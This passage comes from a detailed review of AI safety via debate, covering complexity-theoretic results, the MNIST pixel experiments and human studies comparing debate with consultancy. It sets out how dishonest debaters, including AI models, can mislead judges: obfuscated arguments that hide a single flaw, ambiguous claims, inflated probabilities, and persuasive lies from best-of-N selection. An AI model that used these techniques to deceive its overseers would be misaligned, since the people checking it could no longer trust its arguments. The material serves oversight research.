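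Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies, for several reasons. Under the PSPACE theorem, one can choose a judge program for each problem that makes debate work, but nobody can choose how a human judge reasons. Human judges also make mistakes, which the program never does. The debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the original argument, the honest debater may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the question, which no real system could manage. Later protocols require fewer steps, but only for some kinds of question.

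The theorem shows that a very limited judge can reliably supervise something much more capable than itself, if the rules are right and the debaters are perfect. This answers the objection that such supervision is never possible. Only experiments can show whether a journal editor can do it with real AI systems.

### A judge that sees six pixels

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six of its non-black pixels, picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time. A second judge, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time.

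Both debaters saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing non-black pixels to the judge. They could pick misleading pixels but could not fake them. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. For each image, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies, so its win rate can be compared with the judge's accuracy in choosing among ten digits.

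| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels, % correct | Honest wins if the liar names a digit first, % | Honest wins if the liar names no digit, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 85.2 | 59.7 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 88.9 | 74.4 |

OpenAI's intuitive explanation is that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. In one game the digit is a 5, and the liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve to make it look like a 6. The honest debater then reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. Naming a digit before revealing pixels makes a big difference because a liar who hasn't named one wins if the judge guesses any wrong digit, and can change the lie to suit the pixels already shown.

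The gain is large, but it is little evidence about trained debaters, because Irving and colleagues didn't train any. They used a search program that could consult the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move, which roughly imitates perfect play. So when the liar won with six pixels, on 11.1% of images, it was mostly because lying was the better strategy, not because the honest debater played badly. More training would teach debaters to lie about those images.

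The judge's errors also changed. With random pixels, they were spread fairly widely over the digits, but successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. The search had exposed the judge's weak spots, just as training a model might expose an editor's habit of skipping "routine" calculations. Irving and colleagues suspect that this weakness came from their rule that debaters could show only non-black pixels. The rule stopped an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

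The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels, which is an easy test. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a forum post about an improved version, adds a comparison with consultancy. The judge saw four of 36 squares, and the main measure was how often the first agent chose to defend the right answer. The post reports results for six sets of images.

When the judge had learned only from random squares, debate between perfect players beat consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. Averaging the judge's opinion over every possible choice of squares worked almost as well, trailing debate by at most 2.9 points. Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared once the judge had trained on the protocol it was judging and could see the first agent's answer. On MNIST, consultancy then reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. The post concludes that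 the opponent had mainly been preventing the first agent from choosing rare combinations of squares that fool an unprepared judge.

That could still be valuable, since human judges have weak spots that nobody has trained them out of. But it is a different mechanism from the halving argument, which neither experiment really tests. The judge in the ledger example could have looked up every payment but had no time to add them all up. The judges in these experiments lack evidence instead, since a similar small network that sees the whole digit is right 99% of the time without help. The trained judges in the rerun also learned from the correct answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant to settle.

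### Can training find the honest strategy?

A search program can play almost perfectly with six pixels, but not when every possible sentence is a move. Debaters would have to learn by *self-play*, improving by playing against copies of themselves. Self-play has produced superhuman Go players, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that it should settle on the best strategy in general. In debate, they suggest, both debaters might learn to be honest and, with no lies to expose, gradually forget how to expose them. One could then start lying again and win for a while.

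*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies whether learning can work with so many possible moves. It measures a player's *regret*, which is how much more the player would have earned by using the best single move in every round. If both players' average regret falls to zero, their play over all the rounds approaches a form of equilibrium. Standard methods achieve this, but they have to consider every possible move in every round.

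One shortcut is to assume an *oracle*, a procedure that instantly finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. An oracle alone isn't enough for an efficient method in general, but it is enough if it adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing. Total regret over T rounds with N possible moves then grows in proportion to √(T ln N), so average regret shrinks towards zero, and even an astronomical number of possible sentences adds little regret.

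This is some reason for optimism, but finding the best reply is most of the difficulty for a language model, and the guarantee relies on an oracle to do it. The guarantee also covers average play over all the rounds, while a developer will normally use only the final model. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) try to make the goal itself easier to reach. For certain questions, they give a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

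### The premises

For debate to lead a weak judge to the truth in the way its inventors intended, four things have to be true:

1. The honest side can find the flaw. If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. Using the same model for both sides makes them equally capable. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to detect, though Bob would still have to convince the judge. None of this helps if the flaw is too hard for either of them to find.

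2. The judge can settle the last step. Suppose Alice says that the first mistake in a proof of several thousand pages is Lemma 23.8. She has then accepted everything before it and cannot switch to an earlier step if this objection fails. The dispute may eventually narrow to whether one sentence follows from three others, all containing terms the judge has never met, such as "forgetful functor". In principle the judge can check the logic without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they treat it as an open question whether people can do it reliably.

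3. Training reaches the equilibrium, or gets close enough that the debaters behave in much the same way. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who are only nearly perfect will sometimes miss arguments but won't try to mislead anyone. They admit that this is far from a solid argument.

4. The judge's errors do not favour one side. If a judge who would otherwise choose correctly makes random slips in fewer than half of debates, the truth still wins more often than it loses, and honesty remains the better strategy. A shared prejudice is more dangerous because it can push the truth below half on every question it affects. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, for example. As with ratings, adding more judges would not remove a bias that most of them share.

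## Can a false argument be built so that no one can find the flaw?

Debate depends on the honest side finding the flaw in a false argument. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often prevent this. They had tested the original game with people as both debaters and judges, using physics problems on topics such as icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

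The first judges, recruited from an online platform, did badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions in a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful readers who could not solve the problems themselves.

### Tricks and new rules

At first, dishonest debaters were vague and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers responded with a fixed structure. Each debater listed claims and objected to the other's, one disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Dishonest debaters could then make claims that were each true but misleading together, which left the honest side nothing false to attack. So the researchers added to every round the question of which answer looked better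 given everything in that round.

Ambiguity needed a different solution. Suppose Alice says that a ball on a shortening string "goes faster", without saying whether she means its speed or its turns per minute. Whichever one Bob attacks, she can say she meant the other. *Cross-examination* prevents this by saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement. Bob can later ask Alice's copy what she meant, and the copy can't choose the more convenient meaning because it hasn't seen the rest of the debate. If its answer differs from Alice's, Bob can show the judge both. To avoid contradicting herself, Alice has to settle on one meaning from the start, which Bob can then attack. Since people can't be copied, the researchers suggested using a teammate who had read the debate only as far as the disputed statement.

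Debaters could also gain by overstating a probability. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar says 99.99%, the liar's figure looks better 98% of the time. The researchers scored debaters with a rule that penalises confident mistakes so heavily that the honest figure scores higher on average. They also deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic, because some debaters could otherwise return to the same question forever.

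These rules dealt with the tricks they were designed for, but Barnes and Christiano found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments.

### How to hide a flaw from everyone

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number made by multiplying two large secret primes. Alice claims that it is prime. A fast test tells both debaters that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. The debate then goes like this:

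1. Alice picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be false.
2. Bob knows that at least one claim is false. To say which, he would need to know roughly where a factor lies.
3. He guesses, and Alice divides that range in the same way.
4. When the range is small enough for the judge to check, it almost certainly contains no factor, so Alice wins.

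Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. But they also give a recipe from formal logic that works for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, her first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. She then divides each claim again, using two more such statements, B and C. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, which gives this result:

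| Alice's claim | The only case in which it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B, then A), then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is true |
| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

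The debate over the total of 1,024 numbers has the same problem if one number is false and Bob cannot tell which half contains it. If he chooses a half at random each time, he reaches the false number in one of every 1,024 debates on average, and Alice wins the rest.

Alice can follow an everyday version of the recipe without formal logic. She looks for a relevant claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and would have an even chance of being true if her answer were wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer, then repeats the process. Barnes and Christiano say they could do this for every physics question they studied, and that nothing in the early steps showed which half of the argument contained the mistake.

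The experimental evidence is fairly limited. The post gives examples rather than win rates, and according to a reply under it, the researchers had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, the logical recipe shows that such arguments exist, and the debates show that people can construct them in ordinary language.

### Why not rule against Alice anyway?

Bob can truthfully tell the judge that Alice's argument must contain a mistake, even though he can't say where. If the judge always accepted this, obfuscated arguments would stop working, but a dishonest Bob could also defeat a correct argument by saying the same thing.

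Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If the judge checks 20 randomly chosen steps out of 1,024, a correct argument always passes and an obfuscated one passes 98% of the time. The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Two of the honest physics arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of each had been written out. To favour the honest side on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even 99% may not be enough, because if an argument needs 100 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 37%.

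If the judge penalized every flaw that Bob alleged but could not locate, honest debaters would lose whenever their case needed many steps, and training would teach them to avoid such cases. But if the judge ignored these allegations, training would reward obfuscation.

A reader of the post suggested starting a second debate about whether Alice's argument is the suspicious kind. That might work for factoring. But a physicist may be suspicious because, after solving many problems, they sense that Alice's approach makes this one messier than necessary, and that is hard to prove to a layperson.

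Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might only be trustworthy when an argument is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They believed that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither. Any case for an AI system's safety that relies on debate therefore needs an answer to obfuscation, which later theoretical work has tried to provide.

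### Writing out every step

In the 2018 theory, the honest debater had unlimited computing time. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater needs little more time than it takes to solve the problem once. The honest debater can still win against a liar with unlimited time, and the judge does far less work than either. One debater, Alice, writes down every step as she carries out the task. The other, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

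Some steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. The theory treats human judgement as a black box and calls each question put to it a *query*. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict people's answers, so only the judge's queries take up people's time. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of queries the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the task.

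Since people often disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version with probabilities. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

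Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long task, so the theorem assumes that the final result is not too sensitive to them. Changing each human probability by at most δ must change the probability of the final answer by at most K × δ, for some fixed K. The number of queries then grows with K² but not with the length of the task.

That number may still be huge. With K = 1, the protocol in the paper puts the disputed question to people almost 20 million times, because Alice's estimate has to be accurate to within about a sixth of a percentage point. These figures were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer queries. Even with the full number of queries, the theorem guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, though repeating the debate can raise this.

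Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by limiting how long an argument can be. If Alice has to write down all her steps, Bob can check them in roughly the time she took to produce them. This works for the forty-page proof, because Bob can read every page and show the editor the wrong sign on page 31. Alice can't use the factoring trick, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor. But she also can't defend a true claim if the full argument for it is too long to write down.

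The theorem also assumes that people could check the whole argument if they had enough time, and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that AI systems may not be able to predict those judgements so accurately.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2026 that when Alice writes out everything, the judge needs to read very little. They define the *debate query complexity* of a question as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to guarantee the right verdict.

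They also prove a lower limit. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits. A judge who reads only ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. If there are fewer than n such places, there is some bit of the question that the judge would never read, even when it determines the answer. Their figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit question is this minimum. Letting the judge check places at random can lower it by only about three bits.

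More generally, whenever debate can settle a question efficiently, the judge can decide it by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The debaters therefore do almost all the work, since Alice may have to write an enormous computation and Bob has to find the false step in it.

The theory avoids the problem of obfuscation by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can factor RSA-2048. It also counts bits, which are different from human judgements. Someone might spend an hour deciding whether a study is flawed, although the answer is a single bit. The paper leaves open how questions about human values would change the count.

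### Asking Bob for probabilities

Writing out every step gives up much of what made debate attractive, because the debaters can no longer go straight to the part they disagree about. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare it to making a programmer document in advance why every piece of code works. Their alternative keeps the splitting but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw:

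1. Alice, the *prover*, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the *estimator*, gives it a probability.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining them.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
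5. They repeat this until a person can judge the subclaim directly.

In the last round, Alice's reward is a × (h − p), and Bob's is the negative of that. The probability Bob gave the subclaim is p, and h is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 if false. The multiplier a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".

Earlier rounds use the same formula, but because there is no human verdict yet, h comes from a random draw from Bob's probabilities for the new subclaims, combined by the agreed rule. Bob therefore loses reward if his new estimates contradict his previous one. The stakes rise each round, so if he is caught late, he loses more than he gained earlier. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

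Suppose Alice supports a false claim that depends on all ten of its subclaims. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and says that one subclaim is false but could equally be any of the ten, so each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average reward of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also earns her nothing on average, so she can expect to gain only if she knows which subclaim is false.

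Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly prove that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth well enough to profit. They describe his computing effort as comparable to hers, but this holds only if she splits each claim into very few parts. Their upper limit on his effort includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof also doesn't provide a way to build this Bob, because its procedure needs the correct answers. Training would have to produce him another way, and the researchers suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

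### When an argument is stable

This protocol makes things harder for an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and depends on 100 true subclaims, but Bob says that exactly one of them is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so Alice gains only 0.01 by exposing him. If the stakes rise fourfold each round, he would lose 1/16, or about 0.06, by agreeing with her, so he does better by lying.

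The theorem therefore promises an honest Alice a reward only if her argument is *stable*. In words, small chances of error in the individual subclaims must lead to only a small chance of error in the conclusion. In symbols, let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, z′ a list that may contain errors, and M the rule that combines them. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0:

if P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ × ε.

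This has to hold however the errors occur together. The number ρ also sets how fast the stakes rise.

One of the paper's examples is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Suppose 400 of 600 studies support it. At least 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If the chance that each is wrong is at most ε, the average number of wrong ones is at most 400ε. The chance that 100 or more are wrong is then at most 400ε / 100, or 4ε, so ρ = 4.

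| Argument | Errors that could overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 600 studies agree, with 400 in favour | 100 of the 400 | 4 |
| Most of 99 studies agree, with 50 in favour | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| A proof with 100 steps, all necessary | 1 of the 100 | 100 |

If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol may reject it even though both debaters know it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake and think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. That suspicion seems reasonable for a review of drug studies, but it rules out ordinary mathematical proofs, including the one on the editor's desk. It also makes it hard to argue directly that a program has no security holes, since a single hole refutes the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical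 subclaims in Lean and use this kind of debate for the rest, but that would help the editor only if somebody can put the proof into Lean.

The definition in an earlier preprint used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

### How far stability can take debate

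In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice states an answer for every subclaim. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, and she loses at once if it is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds based on the calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

In the drug example, he picks one of the 400 studies that Alice says are favourable. If her conclusion is false, at least 100 of those studies don't support it, so he has at least a 25% chance of picking one even if he doesn't know which they are. If the argument has d levels of splitting, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For three levels with ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64. About 290 debates would then give a 99% chance of catching the false claim at least once, while an honest Alice with a stable argument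 would win every debate.

This guarantee holds for each question separately and doesn't depend on what the opponent does. The prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob has to adapt his strategy to Alice's.

Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions and read their answers. Such a protocol needs roughly ρ^d queries to find the flaw, counting both Bob's and the judge's. For an argument with three levels, in which every claim depends on 100 others, that is about a million queries. So the obfuscation problem remains for unstable arguments, unless a protocol can use some knowledge of how human judgement works. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

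Protocols without an opponent also need robustness. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single adviser convinces the judge. According to Li and colleagues, the method works if the result would survive errors in a small share of the human answers, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. People's answers seem unlikely to follow such a pattern.

### Treating human judgement as correct

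These protocols also need an argument that ends in questions people can answer. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident about something even when they cannot write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Some of their knowledge comes from seeing many cases, and AI systems learn much of what they know in a similar way. A protocol that splits arguments into steps can make little use of such knowledge.

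The theorems also assume that people answer the final questions correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for disagreement between people, but they leave open what happens when most people are wrong about some questions. If most raters wrongly think a caffeine study is clearly flawed, Alice can win by predicting their mistake and leaving the study out.

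## Does debate help people answer questions about a text they cannot see?

Most of the early experiments on whether debate helps people used long stories. A story makes it easy to create an expert and a non-expert, because someone who has read it can answer questions about the plot that others would mostly have to guess at.

Researchers call this an *information gap*. It is a variant of sandwiching, and in its full form it works like this:

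1. The researchers pick a question about a long story, with the right answer and a tempting wrong one.
2. Two debaters read the story, and each defends one of the answers.
3. The debaters can quote short passages. Software checks each quotation against the story and marks it as verified if the words match.
4. The judge, who never sees the story, reads the arguments and verified quotations and picks an answer.

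The questions come from QuALITY. Researchers choose hard ones, which careful readers answer correctly but people who only skimmed the story often get wrong. Most of the stories are old science fiction, so general knowledge helps the judge little.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, give an example about an alien ship that abducts a group of people. The question is what the ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that damaged passengers would displease its masters, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted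 the ship's assurance that "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." A judge can weigh the two quotations without having read the story.

### Two experiments that found no benefit

The first experiments gave judges some access to the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers each argued for assigned answers without seeing the opposing argument. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and was supported by one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for wrong answers because those are harder to defend.

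The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story in that time. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Quotations helped, but accuracy was slightly lower when judges saw the arguments too.

Afterwards, 91 of the judges answered a survey. Those who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. This was sensible, since they knew one of the two arguments was misleading, but it meant the debate could not help them.

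Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other, so they hired writers to produce counter-arguments for the two-turn experiment. They also chose the better half of a pool of 32 judges and raised the time limit to five minutes per judgement. The judges again had access to the story. The comparison group saw the story and quotations without the arguments.

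The judges could now abstain. The first payment scheme made it worth answering if they were at least 60% sure. They were right 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% after reading both rounds of them. A second scheme raised this threshold to 75%. Under that scheme, judges were right 66.7% of the time without the arguments and 64.7% with them, and they abstained about a fifth of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant.

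The arguments also didn't make the judges' confidence more accurate. Under the first scheme, judges who read them were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than judges who did not. Bad writing doesn't seem to explain this, since researchers who had read the stories gave the arguments more than 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the opposing side.

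### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues then hid the story from the judge completely. Nineteen participants took turns as debaters and judges, including twelve students on New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The judge could ask questions and had no time limit. After every round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and then decided whether to continue.

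To encourage honest probabilities, the researchers ranked judges by this score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability that the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who asks for two more rounds scores −0.25 if they end up 90% sure of the right answer, and −3.42 if they end up 90% sure of the wrong one. A judge who says 50–50 and stops immediately scores −1.

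The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds on average (2.7, compared with 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5%, compared with 5.8%). The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by giving each answer a 50% chance and stopping immediately.

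The judges' mistakes suggest why the opponent helped. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. If a consultant says that nothing in the story supports the other answer, the judge cannot tell whether that is true. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. When judges got debates wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in 46% of cases, and the judge had ended the debate too early in 33%.

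Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely in debates. The average gap between how sure they were and how often they were right was 11 percentage points, compared with 17 in consultancies. Still, when they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

This was the first clear success for debate on a realistic task, though the evidence is not very strong. The difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.04, which means a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the two protocols were equally accurate. Consultancy also began several months after the debates did, when the mix of participants had changed. Adjusting for who was judging raised the p-value to 0.049.

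Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, and debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 offered much less new evidence than people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

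### AI debaters with human judges

A few months later, AI debaters did much better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo for both sides. They started with 30 human judges and kept 21, choosing them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, not by how often they were right. The judges had four weeks to answer 47 questions. Each debate or consultancy had three rounds and at most 900 words.

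People were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but they answered a different set of 24 questions, so that comparison is less exact. AI judges reached 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without help.

The human judges tended to be underconfident in debates, which is safer than being overconfident. They were at least 75% sure of 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Combining up to six judges' verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

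| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Comparison, % correct | Debate, % correct | Confident debate verdicts, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, one turn | 90 seconds | Story alone: 63–70; story and quotations: 72–74 | 68–72 | Not measured |
| 2022, two turns, first payment scheme | 5 minutes | Story and quotations: 74.8 | 72.2 | – |
| 2022, two turns, second payment scheme | 5 minutes | Story and quotations: 66.7 | 64.7 | – |
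| 2023, human debaters | Quotations only | Consultancy: 74 | 84 | 88 (at least 95% sure) |
| 2023, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations only | Consultancy: 80 | 78 | – |
| 2024, AI debaters, human judges | Quotations only | No help: 60; consultancy: 78 | 88 | 94 (at least 75% sure) |
| 2024, AI debaters, AI judges | Quotations only | No help: 48; consultancy: 54 | 76 | – |

The ranges in the first row cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers chose the wrong answer. In the two-turn experiment, the percentages are lower under the second payment scheme because abstentions count as neither right nor wrong but remain in the total.

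### Making the debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also asked what happens as debaters become better at winning. They didn't retrain the models. Instead, they used *best-of-N sampling*, which works as follows:

1. The debater writes N different versions of its next argument, usually 16.
2. Software marks which quotations in each version are genuine.
3. Another AI model, which cannot see the story, reads each version beside a standard reply claiming that the opponent is wrong. It estimates how likely a judge would be to choose the debater's side.
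4. The version with the highest estimate goes into the debate, and the rest are thrown away.

The procedure selects only for persuasiveness, so nobody needs to know the right answer. It made AI judges more accurate in debate, but in consultancy it produced more convincing lies. One might have expected such lies in both settings, because the procedure resembles RLHF in selecting for persuasiveness.

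The arithmetic of the two protocols helps explain the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the consultants are right, and that a judge believes 85% of those who are right and 35% of those who are wrong. The judge correctly rejects the other 65% of wrong consultants, so accuracy is (85% + 65%) / 2 = 75%. If selection raises the shares believed to 90% and 50%, consultants convince the judge more often, but accuracy falls to (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%. If every consultant convinced the judge, accuracy would be 50%.

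When two copies of the same debater argue, one wins whenever the other loses, so the judge's accuracy depends only on how often the copy with the right answer wins. Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, to measure the advantage of defending the right answer. If a debater's rating is E₁ when it defends the right answer and E₂ when it defends the wrong one, the copy with the right answer has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). A 100-point lead for the right answer gives a win rate of 64%, and a 200-point lead gives 76%. In a tournament of 20 debaters, the more persuasive ones had larger leads.

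Selection probably helped the honest debater more than the liar because the stories contained better evidence for the right answer. The rules don't guarantee this, and if selection had helped the liar more, debate would have become less accurate, as consultancy did. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. Consultants could also quote the story, but when a dishonest one left out an awkward passage, no opponent was there to supply it. Khan and colleagues also suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve dishonest consultants.

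The evidence for this trend comes mainly from AI judges. Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker debaters with human judges, who were less accurate than when GPT-4-Turbo was the debater. But those debaters were different models, not the same model with less careful selection. The selection was also mild, and choosing among more than 16 versions made debaters little more persuasive. Training a model over many rounds can produce much stranger ways to win.

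### Why did the results change?

The longer exchanges are probably not the main explanation. In the two-turn experiment, a second round of arguments didn't help. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and that weaker ones became less accurate as debates went on. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters may lie less in open-ended debates because they know their opponent could always get another turn. None of these experiments isolated that effect.

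The debaters' skill matters, since people helped judges more than GPT-4 did in the 2023 experiment. But skill can't explain the whole difference between 2023 and 2024. In an early pilot, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 without any selection and still found that debate beat consultancy. They used different instructions and a different debate format from the 2023 experiment, which may have made the model a better debater.

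The biggest change between the 2022 experiments and the later ones was probably in what the judge could see. A judge with 90 seconds and a search function can find some answers alone, and can ignore two debaters who may be lying. When the story is hidden, the debate is the judge's only evidence. The later experiments therefore better represent a judge who cannot check a claim, but hiding the story also makes it easier for debate to look useful. The accuracy figures from 2022 and the later years are not directly comparable, because the judges and the selection of questions also changed.

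The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared quotations accompanied by arguments with the same quotations alone, which tests whether arguing adds anything to the evidence. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues compared two debaters with one consultant, which tests whether an opponent helps. Both results could be true if an opponent helps mainly by choosing better quotations.

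One of Khan and colleagues' tests with an AI judge supports this explanation. The judge was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, less accurate when it saw quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Adding the debaters' arguments to the quotations therefore helped the liar. Neither of the later studies showed people the quotations without the arguments, so we don't know whether human judges would also do better that way. Testing this would be inexpensive, and the answer would affect how developers should design debates for people.

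Consultancy is also a deliberately harsh comparison. The consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, which is meant to represent the worst that could happen under ordinary RLHF, but a normal assistant usually gives the answer it thinks is right. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it could see the story, so a person who asked it directly and believed the reply would probably have done slightly better than the 88% that people reached by judging debates. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that debate had beaten only consultants who were right half the time. Its researchers knew of no public test with human judges in which any such protocol had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

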